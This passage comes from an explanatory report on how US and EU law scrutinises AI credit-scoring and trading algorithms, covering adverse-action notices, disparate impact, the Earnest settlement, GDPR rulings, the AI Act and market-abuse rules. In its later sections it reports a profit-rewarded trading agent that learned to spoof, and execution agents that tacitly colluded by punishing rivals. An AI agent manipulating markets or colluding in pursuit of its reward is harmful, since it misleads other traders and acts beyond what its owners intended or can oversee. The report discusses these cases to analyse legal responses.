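| Average of those at or just above the pass mark | 40 | 25 |
| Average of all applicants | 42 | 45 |

The applicant falls furthest behind on card use when compared with people near the pass mark (20 points against 10), and on arrears when compared with everyone (30 points against 22). Two lenders with the same model could therefore lawfully put different reasons first. Boosted trees do not award points for each factor, so a lender that uses Shapley values has to argue that they give results similar enough to those of an accepted method.

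The commentary does not require lenders to explain how a factor counted against someone. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. The duty therefore tests whether a lender can name its reasons, but reveals little about the objective behind the decision. A lender could apparently write "payment history" whether it turned someone away because it feared missed payments or because the person paid too promptly to incur late fees.

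In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders not to use an algorithm that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for denying credit, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). In a second circular the next year, it added that the checklist in Regulation B's sample forms would often be inadequate for AI models, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) reported. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), it said the withdrawal was not necessarily final and announced a cut in enforcement.

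The duty is in ECOA and Regulation B, so the withdrawal did not end it. A lender whose model can't produce accurate reasons still breaks the law, and an applicant can still sue, but the CFPB is less likely to act.

### Why willingness to pay was no defence

Fair-lending law distinguishes disparate treatment, where a lender intentionally treats people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact, where a neutral policy puts one group at a disadvantage. For decades, Regulation B recognised both kinds of claim. In a disparate-impact case, the borrower had to identify a policy that caused a statistically significant gap between groups. The lender then had to show that the policy was necessary for a legitimate purpose.

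Coots and colleagues note that creditworthiness is the only business purpose that courts have accepted as a justification. In 1997 a federal court in Illinois required a policy to have a "manifest relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), the lender argued that market forces explained why African American borrowers got worse terms than white ones. The court rejected this argument, citing earlier rulings that such a defence would let lenders set prices on subjective grounds other than creditworthiness.

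The distinction makes economic sense because a borrower's chance of default affects what the loan costs the lender, while a borrower's willingness to accept a high rate affects only how much the lender can charge. If that willingness counted as a justification, a lender could defend almost any gap in rates by pointing out that the borrowers had agreed to it. People with few lenders nearby would pay more for that reason alone. However, sellers in most markets may charge what buyers will pay, and a lender barred from doing so might offer fewer loans.

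In the earlier example of pricing by willingness to pay, borrowers who had not asked other lenders for quotes paid 2.5 percentage points more than equally risky borrowers who had. If most of those paying more were women, the lender would have to justify the gap and could not do so by creditworthiness. The disparate-impact test therefore came close to testing the lender's objective, because it allowed lenders to price by likelihood of repayment but not by willingness to pay, though only when the gap affected a protected group. Coots and colleagues expected courts to apply the same principle to pricing algorithms, but no court had yet decided such a case.

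### The 2026 change to fair-lending rules

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed disparate impact from the regulation. The bureau argues that ECOA's text refers to discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic and lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has found in other civil rights laws. The Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. Defenders of the old rule can point to a 1976 Senate report that left courts and agencies free to consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives.

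A lender can break the new rule by using a neutral input as a proxy for a protected characteristic, but only if it designed or applied the input "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices.

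This standard fits machine learning models badly because boosted trees can learn a combination of inputs that identifies women without anyone designing it. If a validator finds the combination and the lender keeps it, a court might infer intention, but the lender could reply that it kept the inputs because they improved accuracy. A lender that never checked for such combinations would face even less legal risk, so the rule weakens the incentive to test.

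The change took effect on 21 July 2026. By then the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs, including SolasAI, one of the vendors in the FinRegLab study, had sued in a federal court in Washington to overturn it (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The publication expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

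Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026) reports that the CFPB has already closed every examination and investigation that relied on disparate impact. However, the bureau's examiners still have a module on the risks of lenders' models, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures*.

Disparate-impact claims also remain available under the Fair Housing Act, which covers loans secured on homes. According to Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the new rule should therefore matter most for personal loans, credit cards and car loans. Many of the machine learning studies described earlier cover these products.

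### State action and the Earnest settlement

State laws did not change with the federal rule. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with Massachusetts (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, had trained them on arbitrary human decisions and had sent applicants inaccurate reasons for refusals. It also objected to a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status.

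One input was the Cohort Default Rate, the average default rate at the applicant's college. The state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white ones to be refused or to get worse terms on one product. The input may have predicted default well, so a validator who looked only at the model's AUC might have wanted to keep it. Earnest agreed to drop the input and the immigration rule, write policies for its use of AI and report regularly to the state.

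The settlement covered reliability, explanation and fairness, but it produced no court ruling on any of them. Its requirements bind only Earnest, although other lenders can see from it what Massachusetts looks for. Colorado's Department of Law has instead adopted AI rules, which define financial services to include loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The rules may therefore cover a model that decides which late borrowers to call, as well as one that approves loans.

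### Credit scoring in the European Union

In the EU, the strongest rights of people refused credit have so far come from data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. The EU Court of Justice has explained in two judgments what this means for credit scores.

The first ruling, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had contributed to a bank's refusal of a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant might get no explanation, since the bank may not know how the agency calculated the score. National courts have to decide how heavily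 a particular bank relied on a score.

In the second case, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach its result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. This resembles the counterfactual explanations described earlier. A firm that claims its method is a trade secret must disclose it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's.

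The EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further for most consumer loans of up to €100,000. When a lender's assessment involves automated processing, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation and a human review, even if a person made the final decision. The lender must also assess creditworthiness "in the interest of the consumer", to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt. This duty concerns the model's objective, and a score built to find people who will pay late fees would be hard to reconcile with it.

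The AI Act adds rules on the models themselves. It classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud, but does not class systems for company lending or trading this way. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check training data for bias, keep logs, provide for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. Lenders will have to monitor the systems and assess their effects on people's fundamental rights. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

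Most of these duties concern reliability, but one line in the Act's list of technical documents concerns the objective and requires the developer to record "what the system is designed to optimise for". Authorities can request this record, but applicants have no general right to see it. If the developer truthfully records "probability of default", the document would still omit a lender's later decision to rank applicants by profit, unless the authority treats the ranking as part of the system.

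### One refused loan

Suppose a lender has more creditworthy applicants than it can fund and ranks them by expected lifetime value. It refuses an applicant with a 2% probability of default because she never pays late and is unlikely to borrow again, and she asks why she was refused.

| Law | Evidence the lender would need | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA notice | The factors it scored and how it picked the main ones | Explanation |
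| ECOA discrimination ban since July 2026 | That nobody chose or applied an input to disadvantage a protected group | Objective, but only for discrimination |
| Massachusetts law, judging by the Earnest case | Tests for unequal effects, accurate notices and records of how it trained the model | All three |
| GDPR | How her data led to the result | Explanation |
| EU consumer credit directive | A proper assessment of her ability to repay, made in her interest | Reliability and objective |
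| AI Act, from December 2027 | Tests, logs and a record of what the system optimises | Mostly reliability |

The US notice might list only "payment history" and "expected account use". In the EU, an explanation of the kind the Court described could reveal far more. If the lender had to tell her that a few late payments would have got her approved, she would know what it was ranking for. These laws don't clearly oblige the lender to give her the loan, though. US law generally allows lenders to prefer profitable customers, and the EU directive mainly addresses people borrowing more than they can repay.

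### Rules for trading algorithms

The EU's main rules on trading algorithms are in Article 17 of MiFID II, its directive on financial markets, and in a detailed regulation, Regulatory Technical Standard 6 (RTS 6). A firm must test an algorithm before using it or making a substantial change. The tests should show that the algorithm does not behave in an unintended way, follows exchanges' rules and keeps working in stressed markets. When the firm first runs the algorithm live, it must set limits in advance on, for example, the value of the algorithm's orders.

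Once the algorithm is running, the firm must have real-time alerts within five seconds, a way to cancel all unfilled orders immediately, and automated surveillance for signs of manipulation. Each year it must review and validate its systems, including a stress test with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months. RTS 6 mainly tests reliability, because "unintended" behaviour means behaviour the firm did not want. But MiFID II also forbids using trading systems for market abuse, whatever the firm intended.

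The US Market Access Rule, which the SEC used against Knight Capital, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. These brokers' controls must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like errors. The broker must control these checks itself, review them regularly and have its chief executive certify them each year. The rule covers the limits around an algorithm but does not require the broker to show how the algorithm reached its decisions or what reward it learned from.

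Supervisors have mostly applied existing rules to AI. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) said in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions made by AI tools. The UK kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. An FCA review of firms' compliance with it, published in August 2025, found weaknesses in some annual self-assessments and in surveillance for market abuse. The FCA has said that it does not plan extra rules for AI.

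In 2023 the US SEC proposed a rule that came close to a direct test of objectives. It would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology that guides investors' behaviour, including software that puts the firm's revenue ahead of the client's interests. Firms objected that the proposal covered almost any software, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025. Brokers must still act in retail customers' best interest when they make recommendations. In December 2025 FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, warned in an annual report that AI agents with badly designed reward functions could make decisions that harm investors or markets. The warning created no new duty.

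### When nobody intended the harm

Market-abuse law often depends on why a trader placed an order. US futures law defines spoofing as placing a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before it trades. In 2015 a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia under this law. His program placed large orders on one side of the market and small ones on the other. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of the small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of the large ones. The program's programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy".

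The spoofing agent in Byrd's experiment was rewarded for profit and never instructed to spoof, so a prosecutor would find no evidence of intent in its code. The case might depend on what people at the firm knew. A court could treat the spoofing as their choice if they saw it in testing and launched the agent anyway, but intent would be much harder to prove if they never looked for it.

Cartel law has a similar gap. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and Article 101 of the EU treaty requires an agreement or similar coordinated conduct. Rivals that only watch and adapt to each other usually break neither law. The execution agents that punished each other's deviations had access only to prices and their own trades and never communicated, so their owners probably would not have broken these laws. However, firms that deliberately bought the same agent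 to avoid competing would have made an ordinary agreement between people.

### Judging agents by their effects

One response is to judge an agent's behaviour by its effects instead of by anyone's intent. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation already does this in part. Orders that are likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price can count as manipulation without proof of intent. The trader has a defence if the orders had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. EU law requires criminal penalties only for manipulation that is serious and intentional.

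To prevent collusion, the economist Joseph Harrington has proposed banning pricing algorithms that have certain properties, such as rewarding rivals for high prices and punishing them for low ones. An authority would look for these properties in the code, or feed data into the algorithm and observe its responses, much as a deviation test does. It would not have to prove an agreement between firms.

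Critics can object that such tests would penalize innocent conduct, since honest traders cancel orders too. A test of high profits alone would catch the Q-learners with a learning bias, even though their owners would have had no obvious way to know about it. A ban limited to strategies that punish rivals avoids that problem but doesn't cover the extra profit from the bias. Both approaches depend on a simulated market, and the firm and the authority could each build one that supports its case. The legal scholar Yesha Yadav has argued that strict liability also fits algorithms poorly, because even careful firms can't predict everything their programs will do.

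A middle approach would hold a firm responsible for failing to run reasonable tests. This seems the most workable of the three, because it depends on what the firm did before launch and not on the agent's state of mind or on every later effect. But it needs specific standards, because otherwise a firm could satisfy the duty with a single simulation whose traders ignored the order book, and learn nothing about spoofing.

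### One suspicious order pattern

Suppose a trading agent rewarded for profit places 20,000 large sell orders in a month. Of these, 20 trade, and the agent cancels the rest within a second. Just after each large order, it places a small buy order, and 35% of these trade. Every order is within the firm's limits.

| Law | Evidence the authority would want | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| US Market Access Rule | Records of the limits and of who controlled them | The controls may have worked perfectly |
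| RTS 6 | Test results, the yearly validation and surveillance alerts | The firm may have tested for faults but not for this tactic |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation | Order-book data showing that the large orders were likely to mislead | The firm may offer a legitimate reason, such as managing its inventory |
| US spoofing law | Design notes, messages and test reports showing what people intended or knew | Nobody may have asked for the pattern |

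The fill rates would support a case in both the US and the EU, but in the US they would have to substitute for evidence of a person's intent. An EU authority could focus on how other traders reacted, for example by hiding the large orders in a copy of the market, as described earlier.

Under either system, a firm would be in the weakest position if its own reports had shown the pattern before launch, so a careless firm has a reason not to test. RTS 6 weakens that reason by requiring firms to test each algorithm's behaviour and monitor its orders for manipulation. The Market Access Rule does not require firms to test the algorithm itself.
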